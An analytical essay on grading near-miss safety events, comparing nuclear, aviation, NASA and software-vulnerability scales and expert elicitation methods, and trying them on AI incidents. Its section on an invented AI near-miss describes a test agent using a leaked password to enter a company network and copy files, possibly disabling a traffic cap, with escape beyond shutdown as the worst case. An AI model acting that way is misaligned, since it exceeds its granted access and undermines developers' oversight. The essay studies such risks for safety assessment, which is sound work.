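Most of the effort goes into deciding which layers are independent. Two warning signals that run through a single interlock count as one layer, while two full-capacity cooling pumps count as two unless they share something essential, such as a power supply with no backup. Several machines may count as one layer if they all depend on the same operators responding to the same alarm. This is a crude way to handle dependent barriers, because the analyst counts two barriers as one instead of estimating how much more often the second fails once the first has failed.

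Three of the manual's examples start with the same fault in a shut-down reactor, where circulating water removes the heat that the fuel still gives off. Coolant pressure rises, and the valves on the cooling lines close automatically. No harm follows in any of the three cases. In the first, the steam generators are available as a backup, so there are four hardware layers and plenty of time, and the event is rated 0. In the second, the steam generators are open for maintenance, so two hardware layers remain. Temperatures would take five hours to reach their limits, and the event is rated 2. The third happens soon after shutdown, when there is much less time to act. The same two hardware layers exist, but both depend on the operators carrying out a complex procedure quickly, so the analyst counts one layer and rates the event 3.

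The scale is coarse in other ways. One remaining layer and no remaining layer get the same rating, although by the IAEA's own yardstick a layer works about 99 times in 100. The rating tables also generally ignore how long a fault lasted, although analysts may lower the rating if it was very short. At an operating reactor, a month with every diesel generator out of service would probably rate 3, even if outside power never failed, while a single diesel that fails a test with the others available rates 0. In the NRC's calculation, by contrast, the score for a broken diesel grows each day it stays broken.

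### The rule that lets safety culture raise a rating

After assigning the basic rating, the analyst considers whether a common cause could have disabled several safeguards, whether procedures were inadequate, and whether the event points to a problem with safety culture. Any of these can raise the rating by one level. The IAEA treats culture as part of the defences because staff with a poor safety culture may act in ways that the plant's designers did not assume.

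Under the manual, all the additional factors together can add only one level, and the analyst must not count a fault that the basic rating already includes. The result can't exceed the maximum for that type of facility. It can reach the maximum only if one more failure, or one more event of a kind expected in the plant's lifetime, would have caused an accident.

The event must also be "a real indicator" of a cultural problem. The clearest indicator is a breach of the plant's operating limits, which state how much safety equipment has to work and how long the plant may run with less. Others include breaking a procedure without approval, an accumulation of human errors, and a repeat of an event the operator failed to learn from. The IAEA expects raters to make an immediate judgement if they can, and to revise it after a fuller investigation.

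In one of the manual's examples, the control system of a diesel generator failed during a routine test, and staff took the generator out of service for about six hours. The plant's rules required them to test the other two sets of safety equipment, but they didn't. Both sets turned out to be working. The basic rating was 0 because enough equipment had been available all along. The raters raised it to 1 because workers had broken the rules without justification, so the entire rating comes from a judgement about how people behaved.

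The rule doesn't apply to every mistake. At another plant, workers left four valves closed after a test, and a reactor ran for 18 days without the spray system that protects its containment building. The raters blamed human error but kept the basic rating of 1, because that rating already reflected the breach of operating limits.

A rating that includes a judgement about culture is a poor check on a culture measure, because both would include similar judgements. A researcher could instead use the basic rating, which the manual's examples state separately. The case of the closed valves shows that even the basic rating has some of this problem.

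### From two questions to a European regulation

Airlines receive a steady flow of reports, most of them about minor events, and have to decide which to investigate. An industry working group, Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS), designed a method for this, Event Risk Classification (ERC). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, describes it in *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024).

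The analyst first decides what the most credible accident, rather than the worst conceivable one, would have been if the event had escalated. For example, a burst tyre on landing could kill everybody on board, but damage to the aircraft is much more likely. The analyst then judges how effective the remaining barriers between the event and that accident were, and uses the two answers to find a cell in a four-by-four matrix whose bottom row has a single value. The table gives the final values, with those from a draft presented by ARMS (2008) in brackets.

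| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 50 (30) | 102 (100) | 500 (300) | 2,500 (1,000) |
| Major | 10 (10) | 21 (30) | 100 (100) | 500 (300) |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 (3) | 4 (10) | 20 (30) | 100 (100) |
| No accident | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |

Airlines can add these values up to track their risk over time, but the totals depend on the value assigned to each cell. Suppose one airline has three events in the cell for minor damage with ineffective barriers, and another has one event in the cell for a catastrophe with minimal barriers. With the draft values, both airlines total 300. With the final values, the first still totals 300, but the second totals 500. ICAO allows users to customise the values further.

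ICAO considers the method much less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix because the event has already happened, so nobody has to guess how likely it was. That seems right, but analysts still have to judge the barriers. ICAO relies on subject experts for this and gives no figures on how often they agree. It also notes that the method assumes a linear chain of causes, that nobody has reviewed it since 2010, and that the working group no longer meets. The method was designed only for aviation, so other users would first need their own barrier model.

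EU law now prescribes a more mechanical scheme. The European Commission (2020) developed it with the member states and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to help national authorities and the agency assess reported events. The rules for implementing it took effect in January 2023, according to *Regulation 2021/2082 Arrangements for Implementation of ERCS*.

In EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, the analyst first identifies the type of accident that the event would most likely have become and how many people could have died. Together these determine a letter. For a runway collision, the letter is X for more than 100 possible deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, I for one, and E for injuries only. The analyst then goes through eight barriers in a fixed order.

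| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| 4. Situational awareness and action | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 |
| 7. Protections, including "providence" | 1 |
| 8. Low energy (for some types of accident only) | 1 |

The analyst finds the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that were still in place. Earlier barriers don't count. The total, from 0 to 18, converts to a barrier score from 0 to 9, and a low score means the accident was close. The letter and the digit together form the grade. Each grade also has a numerical equivalent for adding events together, which rises tenfold for each point the barrier score falls. Two points of weight therefore lower the numerical equivalent by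 a factor of roughly ten, and a working warning system lowers it by a factor of about 30. The regulation's annex sets these weights but gives no failure data for them.

The score can depend heavily on the analyst's judgement, as an invented example shows. An airliner with 150 people on board begins its take-off run while another aircraft is crossing the runway. The pilots see it and brake in time. With ARMS, an analyst who thinks that only minimal barriers remained would give the event 500. In the European scheme it gets an X, and the digit depends on how the analyst classifies the braking. If it was a late recovery, only barriers 6 and 7 count. The total is 1 + 1 = 2, so the barrier score is 1 and the grade is X1, in the red (high-risk) zone, with a numerical value of 100,000. If it was situational awareness, and the analyst believes that a runway warning system and the later barriers would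 also have worked, the total is 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7. The grade is then X4, in the yellow zone, with a value of 100, which is 1,000 times lower.

Missing information can have a similar effect. If nobody knows whether a barrier was there, the analyst may record it as "remaining assumed", and it then counts as much as one known to have been there. An organisation that investigates less could therefore get better grades if its analysts make generous assumptions.

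### When the list of barriers may be wrong

The European analyst starts with a complete list of barriers, whereas NASA's precursor method allows for errors in the analysts' picture of the system. NASA has risk models of its spacecraft, but these often rely on historical or generic failure statistics. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* explains how anomalies (unexpected behaviour in a real system) can reveal failure mechanisms that differ from those in the model or occur more often than it implies. Such a mismatch is a sign that engineers have underestimated a risk.

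NASA's *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* (2011) describes a process that combines calculation with group discussion. In trials, teams from several disciplines met in sessions resembling the structured brainstorming chemical engineers use to find hazards. They used computer forms to evaluate and grade each anomaly, and developed criteria for screening out unimportant ones. The handbook includes a grading tool and a figure called the Anomalous Condition Risk Index.

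The step most useful for AI is projection, in which the team considers what the same anomaly could do in other circumstances, as well as how close it came to disaster when it occurred. In October 2002, before the handbook existed, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis and hit one of the boosters, without serious effect. An analyst who considered only the booster might have graded the event as minor, but one who asked what else the foam could have hit would have had to consider the wing. Three months later, foam from the same part of the tank hit the wing of Columbia at launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board.

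Hindsight makes this example look easier than it was, since a team that imagines every anomaly in the worst circumstances will raise many false alarms. Two teams may also imagine different circumstances and grade the same anomaly differently. I expect NASA's method to be better at finding neglected hazards than at producing grades we can compare across organisations.

 

### How well do such grades hold up?

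Raters who agree can still all be wrong, so agreement and accuracy need separate evidence. The IAEA considers INES unsuitable for comparing the safety performance of facilities, organisations or countries, and a test of culture measures would require something close to that comparison. Arrangements for reporting minor events differ, consistency at the boundary between Levels 0 and 1 is hard to ensure, and events at Level 2 or above are too few for meaningful comparison. The manual itself also appears to contain an error. In an example about radioactive liquid in an unshielded pipe, the explanation gives a basic rating of 1 for three layers and a worst case of Level 3, but the table gives 0 for that combination, which is also the example's final rating.

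Aviation regulators have tried to reduce disagreement by automating the judgement. The US Federal Aviation Administration grades runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway, from A (a collision narrowly avoided) to D (no immediate safety consequences). Researchers at the Volpe Center, part of the US transport department, built a model to imitate expert ratings using facts such as how close the aircraft came, the visibility, and any evasive action. The same facts always produce the same grade, but because the model imitates the experts, it will probably repeat any mistake they share. Agreement between the model and the experts also can't show whether an A is more likely than a B to end in a collision when similar events recur.

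Software security has the outcome data that aviation and nuclear power mostly lack, because attackers exploit thousands of flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. An analyst answers set questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how much secret data it exposes, and a formula combines the answers. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from servers' memory, scored only 5.0 under the version then in use. Analysts had rated the loss of secrecy as partial, and the formula gave that little weight when the attacker couldn't also alter data or shut the server down.

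CVSS uses a fixed formula, but its scores can still be inconsistent because users often answer its questions differently. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 users and found inconsistent answers for common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 of them, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than before.

The scores also predict attacks poorly. Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, concluded that fixing flaws because of a high CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random. The CVSS base score describes how severe a flaw is, but many organisations use it for a different purpose, deciding what to fix first.

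The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) addresses that second question by estimating the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model trained on records of real attacks. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which maintains both systems, compared them on 139,473 flaws in October 2023. Attackers exploited 3,852 of these in the following 30 days.

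| Rule for choosing flaws to fix | Share of all flaws fixed | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of fixed flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

Picking flaws at random would give about 2.8% in the last column, so the CVSS rule did only slightly better than chance. The EPSS rule missed more of the exploited flaws but required about a twentieth of the work. FIRST has an interest in the result, and the attack records include only what sensors detected, but these weaknesses can't easily explain a gap as large as 4% against 65%.

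Finding this gap required a record of what happened afterwards. More careful scoring would not have revealed it, because even if all 196 users in the survey had given identical answers, CVSS would still have been a weak guide to which flaws attackers use. Similarly, we can't tell from agreement among analysts whether the weights in the European aviation scheme are good.

### An invented AI near-miss on the layer scale

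The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a scale for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. An agent that breaks out of a test on its own needs a different scale. The IAEA's table of safety layers is simple enough to try for such cases. The event below is invented, and the grades only illustrate the method.

A developer is testing an agent on programming tasks in a closed environment. The agent finds a password that an engineer left in a log file, uses it to enter the company's internal network, and starts copying files. A monitoring model raises an alert, and an engineer ends the session 40 minutes later. No files leave the company.

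The worst case is assumed here to be a copy of the model running where its developer can't shut it down, and to belong in the top band. The alert and the engineer together count as one layer, because the IAEA doesn't count surveillance without a means of acting on it. The separate access key protecting the model's weights is a second layer. The cap on outgoing traffic is a third, because it would have stopped such large files from leaving. With three layers, an event in the top band is rated Level 1.

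An investigator then checks whether the layers were really there. If the stolen password also allowed the agent to switch off the traffic cap, two layers remain and the event rates 2. If the engineer also saw the alert only because he happened to be working late when nobody was on duty, the first layer doesn't count either and the event rates 3. Two analysts could settle both questions by checking the network permissions and the staff rota, without agreeing on any probability. In the Hugging Face illustration, they had nothing to check when choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000.

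The scale can also rank events. If another agent tries a blocked network port and gets no further, with four independent layers intact, the event rates 0. We can say the first event was more serious without knowing how likely either was to end in catastrophe.

The IAEA's standard for a layer, about one failure in 100 demands, is the hard part to apply to AI. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than 1% of the time, a developer would need 299 trials in a row without a failure, against agents at least as capable as the one in the incident. If safeguards without such evidence don't count, nearly every serious AI event will rate 3 and the scale will no longer separate them. Counting every safeguard would let a developer improve its grades by adding weak ones. A regulator would have to set a standard between these extremes, and the grades would depend on the standard it chose.

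The nuclear scale also excludes malicious acts and other security events, so a count of layers may overstate the protection against an agent that looks for a way past each one.

Outcome data could eventually improve the weights, as it did for software flaws, but only for outcomes that occur. With enough incidents, researchers could test which missing safeguards best predict that an agent will reach an outside system. They could not assume the same weights predict a catastrophe, because safeguards that keep an agent off another company's server may do little to stop a copy of it from running elsewhere.

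## Can expert judgement supply the missing probabilities?

A conditional-catastrophe score requires an estimate of how likely a catastrophe was, which counting safety layers does not. Most branches have no data, so the estimate would have to come from someone's judgement. Asking one or two analysts isn't enough, since the two in the Hugging Face illustration differed by a factor of 10,000.

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, testing and combining experts' probability estimates. The mathematician Roger Cooke designed one version, the Classical Model. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method that evaluates how well experts perform before combining their answers.

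### Testing the experts first

In Cooke's method, experts answer the questions of interest and a set of seed questions, whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, an expert gives three numbers. If the question is how many minutes the fastest human team took to solve a hacking puzzle, an expert might answer 20, 60 and 300. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true figure is below 20, a 50% chance that it is below 60, and a 5% chance that it is above 300.

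The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many seed questions about 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The calibration score measures how far the actual split departs from this. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas:

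T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

C = the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least T

N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fell in bin k, and pₖ is the share that should have (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05 for the four bins in order). If the shares match in every bin, T is 0 and the calibration score C is 1. The worse the mismatch, the larger T gets and the closer C gets to 0.

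An expert could be well calibrated and useless by giving enormous ranges, so there is also an information score:

I = the average over all seed questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

rₖ is the fraction of the question's range that bin k covers. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave (or the true value, if it lies outside), extended by 10% at each end. If the range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 adds no information and scores 0, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15.

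An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the same seed questions.

This invented example has three experts and 20 seed questions. The information scores are simply assumed.

| Expert | True values in each bin | Calibration (C) | Information (I) | C × I | Weight |
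|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 86.4% |
| Confident | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 13.6% |
| Very confident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2.5 | 0.00035 | 0.03% |

The very confident expert gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true values fell outside them. The narrow ranges can't make up for that, because the calibration scores differ by a factor of thousands and the information scores by a factor of only 2.5.

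### Does weighting by performance help?

Expert judgement needs some testing. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 were statistically accurate. Choosing a panel by reputation would therefore bring in many people whose stated ranges are wrong.

It is harder to establish whether the weights improve the combined answer. Colson and Cooke report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one of the same 33 studies. But that comparison tested the methods on the same seed questions that had set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier comparison over 45 studies. It adds that judging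 the methods by calibration times information may favour performance weighting, which is designed to maximise that product.

A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and checks them on the rest. When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. It did so because its ranges were much narrower, even though its calibration on the held-out questions was worse. That may suit a planner choosing the height of a sea wall, but it is less suitable for a near-miss score, where the main danger is a falsely narrow range. An earlier cross-validation by Eggstaff and colleagues also favoured performance weights, according to Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*. Much of this evidence comes from Cooke and people who work with his method.

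Asking experts for ranges may matter more than weighting them by performance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used answers from 530 experts on 580 seed questions. Averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result was a 46% improvement on averaging their middle estimates. Performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. A scoring programme without good seed questions could use equal weights and still get most of that improvement.

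The calibration score also assumes that the seed questions are independent. If ten of them concern the economies of neighbouring countries, an expert who fails to foresee a regional recession may miss all ten because of that one error. Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts and found that, with dependent questions, a test meant to reject 5% of them could reject as many as 68%. In three real studies from the social sciences, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

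### Which questions could test judgement about AI?

Many questions about AI have known answers. Experts could estimate how a model scored on a test they haven't seen, how long a human team needed for a task, or how often attackers got past a particular filter. The UK AI Security Institute's simulations would provide questions closer to near-misses, such as how often a model carried out an attack that nobody had requested. The analyst would have to ask the experts before they saw the results.

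Forecasts of AI progress have already provided a test of this kind, and the experts did badly. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025 the institute checked the questions that had come due. AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. The specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. The two groups had given probabilities of 21.4% and 9.3%, respectively, to the score that AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems.

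These misses are all in the same direction, which is the dependence problem again. If AI progresses faster than a panel expects, most of its answers about AI tests will be too low together. Ten bad answers could come from a single error about the pace of progress, but the calibration score treats them as ten separate errors. More questions of the same type would add little. Calleo calculates that if the correlation between any two seed questions is at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

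None of these questions tests judgement about catastrophe. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no cases where the analyst knows the outcome and the experts don't. A probability is also harder to check than a quantity. If an expert says that events like the Hugging Face breach end in catastrophe one time in 100,000, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would take about 300,000 comparable events without a catastrophe. An expert who predicts test scores well may know a lot about AI training but no more than others about what an escaped agent would do next. In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks.

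The most useful seed questions would probably concern single branches, such as detection or the step from one server to another. If an expert answered the questions about a branch badly, that would be a good reason to distrust their estimate for it. The last and least familiar branches would remain untested even if the expert did well.

### What happened when experts estimated AI risks

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has gone furthest in eliciting such numbers. Its researchers follow the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then privately revise them. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence without forcing a consensus.

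Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts to estimate the chance of success at one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a crime group has tricked an employee of a large American company and now has to create and install malicious software. The researchers told the experts to assume a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure from professional forecasters, and then showed them five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in order of difficulty. The fastest human teams took 7 minutes on the easiest task and 330 on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI could solve.

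The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven of the twenty people invited answered every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misread the question. The panel spent only 15 minutes on each task.

The wide upper range came largely from a split between two discussion groups. Both groups received the same material, and the organisers had placed colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. One group concluded that solving hard puzzles would help criminals a great deal, because many gangs have limited skills. The other gave much lower estimates because it thought puzzles were a poor guide to real attacks, which involve many connected problems. The experts within each group moved closer together, but the two groups settled on different answers. In the second group,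 for example, the first estimates for the easiest task were 75%, 25% and 25.5%, and the expert who had said 75% came down to 30% after the discussion.

The same organisation then built the nine models of cyberattack risk mentioned earlier. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes them in detail. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of the steps in an attack, each conditional on the step before.

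Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 specialists and nine took part. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and then revise them after a workshop. Each set had a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts agreed much better on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value.

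Ideally, experts would give wider ranges when their estimates are far from the group's, but they also differed in how much they did this. The researchers measured it as a correlation for each expert, which varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. They weighted the experts equally rather than by performance. To combine the answers, a computer picked one expert at random, with every expert equally likely to be chosen, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculated the total damage. It repeated this many times.

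Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the results support that caution because the shape of an estimated range can reverse a result. In seven of the nine models, then-current AI raised the expected damage. In the other two, the expected damage fell, partly because the ranges estimated with AI were narrower and more symmetrical than those without it, which lowers an average that depends on rare, very large losses.

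The method is hard to apply to near-misses because it needs a baseline without AI, which the incidents of 2026 lack. The researchers also acknowledge that choosing realistic values becomes a different problem when an attack has never happened. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that one model takes up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of skills. A programme that scored dozens of near-misses a year would therefore need to reuse one model for many events, as the NRC does with its plant models. The researchers intend the method to cover loss of control as well, but they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks.

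### Writing the scenario before estimating it

Experts can estimate only the scenarios they are given. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that this is the central weakness of AI risk analysis, because many possible catastrophes have never been imagined. They propose a repeating cycle in which standing teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios, insurance underwriters assign probabilities and losses to them, and decision-makers summarise the results. Repeating the cycle is meant to increase the number of events that have been imagined. They recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent of each other.

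They model this on an exercise that the US government runs under its terrorism insurance programme. Insurers receive a scenario in which a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta and spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The scenario gives the time of day, the size of the bomb and the wind direction. Insurers must estimate their losses.

But the insurers in this exercise estimate only the damage if the bomb goes off, using their own records of the buildings and workers they insure. A near-miss score also needs an estimate of how likely the harm is. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate that too for AI, but underwriters have no claims history for AI catastrophes to base it on. Underwriters who only fill in a form also don't lose money if their estimates are wrong, as they would if they sold policies at the wrong price.

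People tend to find a scenario more believable as it gains detail, although each added detail can only make it less probable. Separating the writers from the underwriters may reduce this bias, since the underwriters are not attached to the story.

I think the proposal is more promising for finding missing branches than for supplying probabilities. Writers could start from the recorded state of a near-miss and work out several ways it might have continued. A team that had done this for earlier, smaller escapes might have thought of agents sharing what they learned.

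### How the pooling rule changes the score

Suppose a panel has done all this work and its members still disagree. Five experts estimate the chance that a near-miss, event A, would have ended in catastrophe, and their invented answers are 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻².

The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five, about 2.2 × 10⁻³. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product, which is equivalent to averaging the exponents. They average −4.6, so the geometric mean is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The choice of rule changes the score almost 90-fold. By the NRC's thresholds, the arithmetic mean is a significant precursor, and the geometric mean is a precursor but not an "important" one.

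Either the arithmetic or the geometric mean can be defended. If the experts hold five rival theories, each with a one-in-five chance of being right, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is the correct overall probability. It gives the highest estimate great influence, and the expert who said 10⁻² contributes about 91% of the total. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five experts are estimating the same number and tend to be wrong by some factor in either direction. However, it is sensitive to very low estimates, and a single estimate of zero makes the pooled score zero.

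Cooke's method and SaferAI's sampling both average arithmetically. In SaferAI's ransomware model, a few very high estimates pulled the average damage implied by the human experts above at least three-quarters of the simulated values. Weighting experts by performance would also change the result. For example, if event A's most worried expert got a weight of 5% instead of 20%, and the others shared the rest equally, the arithmetic mean would drop to 7.4 × 10⁻⁴, below the level for a significant precursor.

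A larger panel of experts may not give a more reliable estimate. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning huge errors are fairly common. The average forecast may never converge as more experts join, because the next forecast can always be extreme enough to shift it.

The choice of rule affects the ranking of events less than it affects their estimated probabilities. If every expert thinks event B was ten times as likely as event A to have ended in catastrophe, B's estimate will be ten times A's under any of these rules. With event C, the experts also disagree about the order. Four think it was twice as likely as A to have ended in catastrophe, while the most worried expert thinks it was a tenth as likely.

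| Pooling rule | Event A | Event B | Event C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻² | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Geometric mean | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Median | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

A ranks well above C under the arithmetic mean but below C under the other two rules. So the ranking depends on the choice of rule unless the experts broadly agree on the order.

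A ranking could be enough to check a culture measure, because a rank correlation doesn't depend on absolute values. But the same people would have to rate every developer's events. If one panel rated OpenAI's near-misses and another rated Anthropic's, a difference between the panels, like the one between SaferAI's two discussion groups, would look like a difference between the companies.

### Language models as raters

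A language model could rate every event. SaferAI used one for the other eight cyberattack models, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and asking it to answer as each. Murray and colleagues could compare its estimates with the human panel's in the ransomware model. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of total risk could be lower by more than a factor of ten. It sometimes gave a lower estimate when the hypothetical AI could solve a harder task, which makes no sense because that AI could by definition solve the easier ones too.

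The five imaginary experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Their agreement is weak evidence that their answers are right, because all five were the same model with different instructions. Different models may be somewhat more independent, and an analyst can test them on seed questions as Cooke tests people. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, mainly because they reduced the influence of unreliable models. Simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong. Models can answer far more seed questions than people can, but there are no seed questions about catastrophe for them either.

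The closest trial to near-miss scoring comes from the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which uses a language model to classify public reports of AI incidents. For the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with AI research backgrounds independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus. Eight language models classified the same incidents from the same instructions.

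The reviewers agreed only modestly. The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm, which each reviewer rated in ten categories per incident, and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Compared with the consensus, several models matched or beat 0.31 on severity, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the team rewrote the instructions for the EU question, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five of the tracker's classifications. It also gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, on average.

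This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the models are scored on their agreement with the consensus, while the human score is the two reviewers' agreement with each other before any discussion. Each reviewer helped form the consensus, so each would probably have agreed with it more than with the other reviewer. The team also improved the instructions using the same ten incidents it used for the final comparison, and it plans to hold back new incidents for a later check.

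Near-misses pose a more basic problem, because the tracker's severity ratings measure harm that occurred. A careful reviewer and a careful model would both give a low rating to an unnoticed gap in monitoring, so they could agree perfectly and still fail to measure how little protection remained. Raters can also agree because they relied on the same news reports or share an impression of the company involved. Testing a rater's accuracy requires events whose outcomes the rater doesn't know, and no such events exist for the last steps before a catastrophe.

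## Can capability thresholds take the place of probabilities?

Instead of estimating a probability, an analyst could grade a near-miss by the abilities of the model involved. Developers can test those abilities, but nobody can test what an escaped agent would have done next. An escape from a test environment would count as more serious if the model can break into well-defended systems by itself than if it struggles with beginners' hacking puzzles.

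Developers already classify their models by capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined by a developer or regulator, at which the developer must apply stricter safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of the Forum has published a safety framework that names advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. The Forum acknowledges that setting and testing thresholds for cyberattacks can be difficult.

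Capability thresholds are better at ruling out a catastrophe than at ranking near-misses. If a model can't carry out the steps to a catastrophe, the chance that its escape would have ended in one is close to zero. If it can, the chance could be almost anything, because the model might not have tried or somebody might have stopped it. The two analysts in the Hugging Face illustration could agree that the agents were capable of causing a catastrophe and still differ by a factor of 1,000 over how likely the agents were to try.

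### How OpenAI and Anthropic declare a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The highest level is Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach it, in cybersecurity.

OpenAI took less than a month to go from suspecting that Astra had Critical cyber abilities to declaring that it did. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out such abilities, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still called the evidence preliminary. After more tests, the company declared on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means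 that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The finding requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features.

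These dates would affect a near-miss score. Suppose an Astra agent had escaped in the same way on 6 August, 8 August and 2 September. Its abilities would have been much the same each time, but on 6 August OpenAI had not announced any concern about a Critical level, on 8 August it could not rule one out, and by 2 September it had declared one.

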